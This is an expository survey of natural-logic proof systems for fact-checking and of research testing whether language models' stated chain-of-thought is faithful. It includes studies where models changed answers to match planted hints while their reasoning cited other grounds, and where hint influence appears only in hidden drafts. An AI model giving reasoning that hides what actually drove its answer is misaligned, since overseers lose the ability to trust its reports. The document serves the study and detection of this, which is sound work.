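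In the bad proof, Anne Rice is two different people and New Jersey is part of New Orleans, yet the verdict, "refuted", is correct. With six relations and three spans, 28 of the 6³ = 216 possible proofs end in "refuted", so checking the verdict cannot distinguish the correct proof from the other 27.

ProoFVer makes mistakes like this. In one case it correctly refuted a claim but failed to recognise that "Highway" is equivalent to "Highway". Aly and colleagues found that it assigned the wrong relation to 16% of identical spans, usually independence. They suspect it learned shortcuts from its automatically generated training proofs. This is plausible because a single independence relation anywhere in a proof forces the verdict "not enough information". A model that recognised such claims by some other cue could therefore assign independence to any span and still reach the right verdict.

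Relations that each look reasonable can also combine to produce a wrong verdict. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", ProoFVer wrote one negation for "neither a drama" and another for "nor comedy". The two negations cancelled out, so ProoFVer returned "supported", although the evidence describes the series as a comedy drama. Krishna and colleagues attribute this error to a limit of natural logic.

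Both later systems choose relations using information that the proof leaves out. QA-NatVer scores each possible proof partly by the probability that the language model assigns to its verdict, given the whole claim and all the evidence. The system can therefore give a proof a higher score because it agrees with a verdict that the model reached without one. Removing the probability score lowered accuracy on FEVER from 64.0% to 60.3% in the version with a smaller language model.

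The zero-shot system does something similar for single relations. In one example, the claim is that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, and the evidence dates them to 1837 and 1836 respectively. The model matches "was published before" with the two dates and writes a short explanation of why they refute it. A keyword search then uses the explanation to narrow the relations the system can choose. Without these signals, average accuracy fell by 6.8 points. But Strong and colleagues leave the explanation out of the proof, so a reader sees the relation but not the comparison of dates that helped decide it.

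### Discouraging proofs that are right by accident

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, tried to prevent accidental successes during training. In their system, a network based on GPT-2 gives each phrase of the hypothesis a relation to the premise. A parser determines how to project each relation, and a program joins the results. The training items from SNLI have labels but no proofs, so the network tries a sequence of relations and receives a reward if the resulting label is correct. On its own, this reward would also reinforce wrong sequences that happen to give the right label.

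Introspective revision changes some of the relations before the network learns from them. It looks up matching words in WordNet and tries the relations it suggests, favouring changes that produce the right label. If the label is still wrong, it looks for a single change that corrects it. Three graduate students judged 80 of 100 explanations from the full system plausible, compared with 68 without revision and 67 with revision but no WordNet. Revising only to correct the label therefore did not improve the explanations. On a dataset with known intermediate relations, even the full system got only 52% of them right.

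The system generalised well to new combinations. On Yanaka and colleagues' test of unseen pairings of quantifiers and replacements, its accuracy fell from 98.4% in training to 95.1%, while BERT's fell from 100% to 69%. The parser gives the system the direction of each quantifier, but this cannot fully explain the result, because BERT did no better when given the same information. However, adding an unfamiliar opening such as "Near the shore" to both sentences cut the system's accuracy to about 61%, although identical phrases should only add an equivalence.

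Replacing GPT-2 with BERT shows how a model can make its decision before it writes the relevant step. In one example, the hypothesis has a biker riding next to the ocean, while the premise has a fountain. The GPT-2 version writes alternation at "the ocean", where the conflict is. The BERT version writes it at "A biker rides", then writes equivalence for everything else so that the label stays the same. Unlike GPT-2, BERT is an encoder, so its vector for the first phrase can already contain information about the last one. In the human evaluation, the BERT version decided at the first phrase in 82% of cases, and the students found only 29 of its 100 explanations plausible. This problem occurred even though its labels still followed from its relations by the same rules.

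### Small edits with ordinary labels

*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the seven relations with ordinary NLI labels. A language model turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits, and an existing NLI model labels each step. If every step is labelled "entailment", the overall answer is "entailment". Otherwise, the answer is the first label that is not "entailment".

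| NLI model | Test set | Direct answer | With small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | MNLI | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SICK | MNLI | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SICK | SICK | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | SICK | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | MNLI | 83.6% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | SICK | 60.4% | 61.1% |

The edits improved RoBERTa's performance on unfamiliar data but worsened it on familiar data. Negru and colleagues suggest that the NLI models had overfitted to full premise–hypothesis pairs and were not adapted to such small changes. Their four evaluators gave the explanations an average score of about 70% on both datasets. When they judged only the edits and ignored the labels, the scores rose to 96% on SICK and 83% on MNLI, so the labels were often the weaker part.

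The rule for combining labels can also give the wrong answer when every label is right. To get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", one can replace "cat" with "poodle" and then insert "not". Each step is a contradiction, so MorphNLI's rule returns "contradiction", but the premise entails the hypothesis. The natural logic automaton gets this right because it distinguishes alternation from negation. Negru and colleagues tried that automaton, but it performed worse, perhaps partly because ordinary labels do not make this distinction.

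### Formulas and a theorem prover

A theorem prover gives a stronger guarantee, because it accepts only conclusions that follow from the formulas. In *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025) prompted Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to translate both sentences into first-order logic and then choose a label. They also gave the formulas to the prover Prover9, so that they could compare the label the model chose with the label that followed from its formulas.

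| Items and correct label | Answer without formulas | Answer after writing formulas | Prover's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation, contradiction | 15.6% | 60.0% | 98.9% |
| quantifiers, contradiction | 3.5% | 82.5% | 27.2% |
| quantifiers, neutral | 96.9% | 29.2% | 100% |
| monotonicity, entailment | 58.3% | 46.8% | 16.7% |
| monotonicity, not entailment | 34.8% | 47.8% | 90.9% |

Writing formulas usually improved the model's own answers, but the formulas often did not support those answers. On the quantifier items labelled "contradiction", the model answered 82.5% correctly, but the prover could derive the contradiction for only 27.2%. Noble and colleagues suspect that the model often failed to connect the premise's formula to the hypothesis's. If the model translates "bought a laptop" with one symbol in the premise and another in the hypothesis, the prover treats the symbols as unrelated.

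The high scores for "neutral" and "not entailment" are misleading, because the prover returns those labels whenever it finds no proof, so even two unrelated formulas would count as a success. On the monotonicity items, the two labels' scores average 47% to 54% for all three methods, which is close to guessing. Zephyr is a small, older model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate, but they do show that a model can write formulas and then give a correct answer that does not follow from them.

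### Is logical soundness the right standard for fact-checking?

Even a correct proof may not make a claim safe to publish. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a conclusion can follow from true premises and still mislead people. The approaches they criticise include ProoFVer and the zero-shot system.

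Suppose the evidence establishes that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who hear "A or B" usually take both to be possible, so they would conclude, without support from the evidence, that other countries might face higher tariffs. Similarly, the claim that an increase for France is possible follows from the evidence, but it suggests that the increase might not happen.

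Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model what readers would infer from a claim. A logic-based system would then check each inference, and the claim's score would fall if the evidence did not support some of them. They support this proposal with examples and earlier research on human reasoning, but do not test a fact-checker or measure how often such claims occur.

The best reply is that logical soundness concerns only whether the claim must be true if the evidence is. In the tariff example, the "supported" verdict is correct even though the claim is misleading. A fact-checker could report separately whether the evidence entails the claim and whether the wording is likely to mislead.

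Chan and colleagues consider adding a second criterion but object that requiring claims to pass both would reject inferences people reasonably accept. For example, if a source says that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, people accept that it may not, although this does not follow logically. Their objection is a good one if the two criteria are combined into a single pass-or-fail verdict, but it does not apply if the two results are reported separately.

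Their own proposal also mishandles this example. If someone quoted the source's sentence word for word, readers would infer that the Federal Reserve may not raise rates. The logic-based check would fail to derive this, so the system would lower the score of an accurate quotation. To avoid that, it would need to compare what readers infer from the claim with what they would infer from the source.

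## Checking the reasoning a model states

Fact-checking systems such as ProoFVer compute a verdict from a written proof by a fixed rule. An ordinary chatbot writes some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then an answer, but nothing in its design guarantees that the answer comes from the reasoning.

### Correct, consistent and faithful reasoning

A model's stated reasoning raises three separate questions: whether the steps are correct, whether the answer follows from them, and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that produced the answer. Natural logic can settle the first two from the text alone, but the third requires evidence about the model itself.

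"No student without a laptop passed" entails "No student without a computer passed", because "laptop" is narrower than "computer" and is in an upward position. Here are five derivations a model might write for this pair:

| Stated relation of "laptop" to "computer" | Stated position | Answer | Steps correct? | Answer follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrower | upward | entailment | yes | yes |
| narrower | upward | neutral | yes | no |
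| narrower | downward | neutral | no | yes |
| narrower | downward | entailment | no | no |
| broader | downward | entailment | no | yes |

Three of the five rows end in the right answer, but two of those three mark the position incorrectly. In the fourth row the answer contradicts the steps, and in the last row two mistakes cancel out.

Any of the five could be faithful or unfaithful. A model might judge the pair by word overlap and then write the first row because its training data contained many similar explanations, in which case its steps would be correct but unfaithful. Another model might account for "no" but miss "without" and write the third row, which would faithfully report a faulty process.

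### Grading each step

To grade free-form reasoning against natural logic, a grader can proceed as follows:

1. Find the edit the model describes, such as "laptop" becoming "computer".
2. Record the word relation it states.
3. Record the direction it states, and the part of the sentence to which that direction applies.
4. Record the final label.
5. Compare the edit, relation and direction with the answer key, and mark each one correct, wrong or missing.
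6. Work out which label the stated relation and direction imply, and compare it with the model's answer.

The scope in step 3 matters because "'laptop' is in a downward position" is true of the phrase "without a laptop" but false of the whole sentence. A grader who ignored scope would mark a correct remark about the phrase as an error. Some models will also justify "neutral" with a counterexample. This is valid but doesn't include a direction, so it needs its own category.

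The prompt can make the steps easier to extract. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human-written explanations, and prompts for numbered steps of one sentence each, followed by a final sentence with the label. A variant of the prompt also supplies the correct answer. Reasoning produced with that variant may be useful for other purposes, but it cannot be evidence of how the model would have found the answer.

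People agree more when they judge separate elements than when they give an overall impression. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators judged whether the reasoning in each response was formal or everyday in style. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.29 for models trained to reason at length and 0.15 for the others. When they marked explicit signals separately, agreement for the reasoning models rose to 0.48. Style is vaguer than correctness, so a natural logic grader should be able to do better.

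Having a language model do all of the checking is riskier. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied illogical shortcuts that models took without any planted hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own reasoning in a separate chat, it flagged all 13 cases in which people had confirmed such a shortcut. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 cases without a confirmed error, so only about a quarter of its flags were right. With a natural logic answer key, a model would only have to extract the steps, and a program could grade them.

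### Altering a step

A researcher can test whether the answer depends on a stated step by altering the step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. The later text is deleted because it often repeats earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on a single step had little effect when the rest of the reasoning stayed in place, and attributes this to redundancy.

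Natural logic predicts what should happen after each alteration. The following design is a proposal that combines published methods:

| Relation in the text | Position in the text | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| narrower | upward | entailment |
| narrower | downward (altered) | neutral |
| broader (altered) | upward | neutral |
| broader (altered) | downward (altered) | entailment |

A model that ignored the steps would answer "entailment" in every row. A model that answered "neutral" whenever the text looked wrong would do so in the last three rows. Only a model that combined the two stated facts would match all four predictions, so altering both steps is more informative than altering either alone.

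Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of the single-step test on a chatbot with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the chatbot continued from there. The researchers also cut the reasoning off at various points and asked the chatbot for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

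Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways the stated reasoning might help even if its content did not matter. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the chatbot extra computation but did not raise accuracy. Paraphrasing it left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit did not come from a code hidden in the wording. Because the researchers could not independently observe the chatbot's real process, their tests could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not establish that the reasoning was faithful.

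A more recent study, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what a test based on natural logic requires. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into the answer, such as adding up the points on a grading checklist, so every edit to the structure implies one correct new answer. The table shows how often the two largest of the study's 12 models gave an answer that matched the structure, before and after an edit.

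| Task and written structure | Llama 3.1 70B, before | After | Qwen3 235B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grading chemistry answers, checklist | 70% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| checking a statement against a table, query | 47% | 64% | 66% | 77% |
| fact-checking, yes-or-no questions | 81% | 74% | 45% | 12% |
| predicting a program's output, record of its variables | 60% | 47% | 74% | 17% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that such structures influence models without reliably determining their answers. That fits Qwen's results on the last two tasks, but on the first two its answers matched the structure about as often or more often after the edit. Their main score counts an item only if the answer matches both before and after the edit, so it can never exceed the score before the edit, and some of the drop they report comes from this definition. The difference between tasks is more informative.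 A model can often work out a short program's output from the program, but it needs the checklist to know how many points each part of a chemistry answer earns.

Firmer instructions to follow the structure helped only a little. Most of the problem went away when an external tool computed the answer, as the proof-based fact-checkers would lead one to expect.

A model that keeps its answer after an edit may have ignored the edited step, or it may have read "a laptop is broader than a computer" and recognized the mistake. It is difficult to tell these cases apart automatically. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used a language model to sort continuations in which an altered step had not led to a wrong answer. The model classified between 4% and 89% of them as silently bypassing the error, depending on how its instructions were worded. Two people with written definitions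 agreed on 97% of a sample that also included wrong answers, so people should check at least some of these cases.

### Altering the internal state at a stated step

Editing the text leaves a visible contradiction, which the model may react to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by leaving the text unchanged and swapping the model's internal state at the words that state a step. Each item was a chain of two to six lookups among invented names, so they could calculate the new answer each swap should produce.

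For Qwen3-4B, swaps produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for swaps at random positions. Text edits produced it in 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, most of all on the easiest items, where the gap between the two methods was 20 points.

A control experiment weakens that conclusion. The researchers also swapped the state at the original fact in the prompt. The answer must depend on that fact because the names are invented, yet this swap produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Swaps can therefore miss real dependence, which may explain part of the gap. The result is still good evidence that Qwen3-4B usually used its stated steps, at least in lookup tasks.

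### Changing the sentence

The experiments so far test how the stated steps affect the answer. A researcher can also test how the sentence affects the steps, by changing the sentence. In "No student with a laptop passed", "laptop" is in a downward position. A model that wrote "upward" when the sentence had "without" should now write "downward" and change its answer to "neutral", while still stating that "laptop" is narrower. Replacing "passed" with "slept" should not change the relation, the direction or the answer. If the stated direction follows such changes across many sentences, the model has some way of tracking it. But the model might track the direction only when it writes explanations, and choose its answer in some other way.

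Earlier work on NLI explanations used a looser version of this test. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) inserted words that changed a model's label and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, inserting "blue" into the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the explanation didn't mention "blue". The paper also built new inputs from the reasons in an explanation and checked whether the model still gave the same label.

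Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted either a random word or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into items from e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. They measured the correlation between whether the insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. They used a correlation because counting only the insertions that changed the answer would reward a model that mentioned every insertion.

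For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the model mentioned it was near zero at first. After training that rewarded a mention only when the insertion had mattered, the correlations for random words rose to 0.54 and 0.40. If half the insertions matter and the model mentions half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.54 means that in 77% of cases the model either mentions an insertion that mattered or leaves out one that didn't. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions, but it gives identical figures for a different test, so one pair may be a copying error. Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other.

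In this training, the model received its answer before writing the explanation, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. Cheah and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has the first if it states what influenced the answer, and the second if the answer depends on it. A model's explanations could have either without the other.

The distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict over model size. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually depended less on their written reasoning. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, compared 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the same on e-SNLI, where scores rose from 0.20 for the smallest Llama model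 to 0.89 for the largest. These two later studies measured how well explanations matched the models' behaviour when the input changed. A large model could describe the influences on its answer well without needing to write them down before answering.

A model's explanations can also help predict how it will answer related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions. An equivalent test for natural logic would check whether a model that describes "without" as reversing the relation also treats it that way in new sentences.

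*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) comes closest to using the logic of the explanation. If the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", its method replaces "dog" with "animal" and checks whether the new hypothesis holds. The replacement is safe here because "dog" is in an upward position. It would be unsafe in "No dog is barking at the girl", where "dog" is in a downward position, so a general version of the method would have to check the direction first.

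Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object to all tests of this kind. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they argue that these tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because the tests do not examine whether the same internal computation produces the explanation and the answer. The tests do leave that question open, but inconsistency is still informative. If a model's stated direction stays "upward" when its answers treat the position as downward, the stated direction does not describe how the model reached those answers.

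### Adding a hint

A third kind of test adds something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then checks whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They biased difficult reasoning questions by adding, for example, an answer suggested by an authority or solved examples whose answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their stated reasoning gave other grounds.

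*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, the researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are not typical of all reasoning models. Three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so the measured rates also depend on the method used.

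They depend on which text one reads, too. Many models write a long private draft before the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Hint-related words appear in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| the draft and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| the draft only | 55.4% |
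| the visible answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

The search terms included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which a long draft may contain by chance. Some models would also have given the same wrong answer without a hint. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large, so anyone grading natural logic steps should grade the draft if it is available, and report which text they graded.

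In these tests, natural logic's answer key can expose a misleading hint that the model never mentions. Suppose a prompt for the laptop pair adds that a professor thinks the answer is "neutral", and the model changes its answer to match. No correct derivation leads to "neutral", so the model has to misstate the relation or the direction, or give an answer that does not follow from its steps, and step grading will find the error. A hint towards the correct answer leaves no such error to find. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, hidden influences are hardest to detect when the derivation is correct.

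Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since a short text cannot describe everything that affects a large network. They found that other tests often classified the same reasoning as faithful. They also sampled responses repeatedly. Given a hint from a professor, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

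The repeated sampling only weakly supports their case. A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, but a user normally reads one. Their causal analysis is stronger support. They found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer partly through the written steps. In the laptop example, a hint might lead the model to write "downward", and that word might then lead it to answer "neutral". The answer would depend on the stated step, but a reader would still not learn why the model wrote that step.

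### Are one-edit inferences too easy?

The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model must be using it when it cannot solve the task without it. Lanham and colleagues found that their models depended on written reasoning more for longer sums than for shorter ones. Jia and Mu studied the question on a larger scale by taking questions a model had answered correctly, altering one step of its reasoning, and measuring how often the error led to a wrong answer.

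| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu also altered different things in different tasks, so their best comparison is between tasks where they altered a number. This misled Gemma in 3.9% of the school problems and 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. The 40.9% figure is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample from the hard tasks found carried-over errors in 24% of it, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in long reasoning, was rarely misled on any of the three sets. It may have read the altered steps and corrected them, so its low rates do not show that it ignored its reasoning.

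A harder task does not guarantee that a model will depend on the steps it states. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup tasks, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer. Swaps gave the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two lookups and 30% with six. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% throughout.

Many current models probably don't need written steps for items as easy as the basic laptop pair. Qwen3-8B, for instance, was almost perfect on Doan and colleagues' negation items when it answered immediately. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 one-edit items right immediately and 99 right after writing out its reasoning. Then it gets at least 94 right both ways, so the written steps were unnecessary for nearly all its correct answers. The steps could still accurately describe what happens inside the model, but the correct answers wouldn't be evidence of that.

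A better test would first measure a model's accuracy on each type of item with and without written reasoning, then study the types on which the model is near chance without it and accurate with it. Good candidates are inferences with several edits whose joins are determinate, or with three or four reversals above an invented noun. Researchers should still alter the model's written steps on these items, because a model may need to write something without using the text as a reader would understand it.

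### What each result permits

Stated reasoning has to meet the fewest requirements when it is used only to check an answer. If every step is correct and the answer follows from the steps, the answer is right, just as a correct proof is still correct when a student copies it from a book. This holds even if the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that the model reached the answer some other way.

A reader can look for the first wrong step in the stated reasoning. That step shows where the written argument fails, but the model may have gone wrong elsewhere. To check, the reader can correct the step and let the model continue. If the answer becomes right, the wrong step was at least sustaining the mistake. If the answer doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the error lay elsewhere, because Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than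 edits that repaired one.

Inferring the process requires much more, and no single measure is enough. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same explanations. One proposal is to run three experiments on the same natural logic items. In the first, the stated direction should change when the sentence's direction does. In the second, a researcher alters the stated relation and direction, and the answer should match all four predictions. In the third, swapping the internal state at the word "upward" with the state at "downward" from another response should reverse the answer. If a model passed all three, there would be good grounds for treating its stated direction as part of how it reaches its answers on that type of item. The experiments would not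 show how the model worked out the direction before writing it down.
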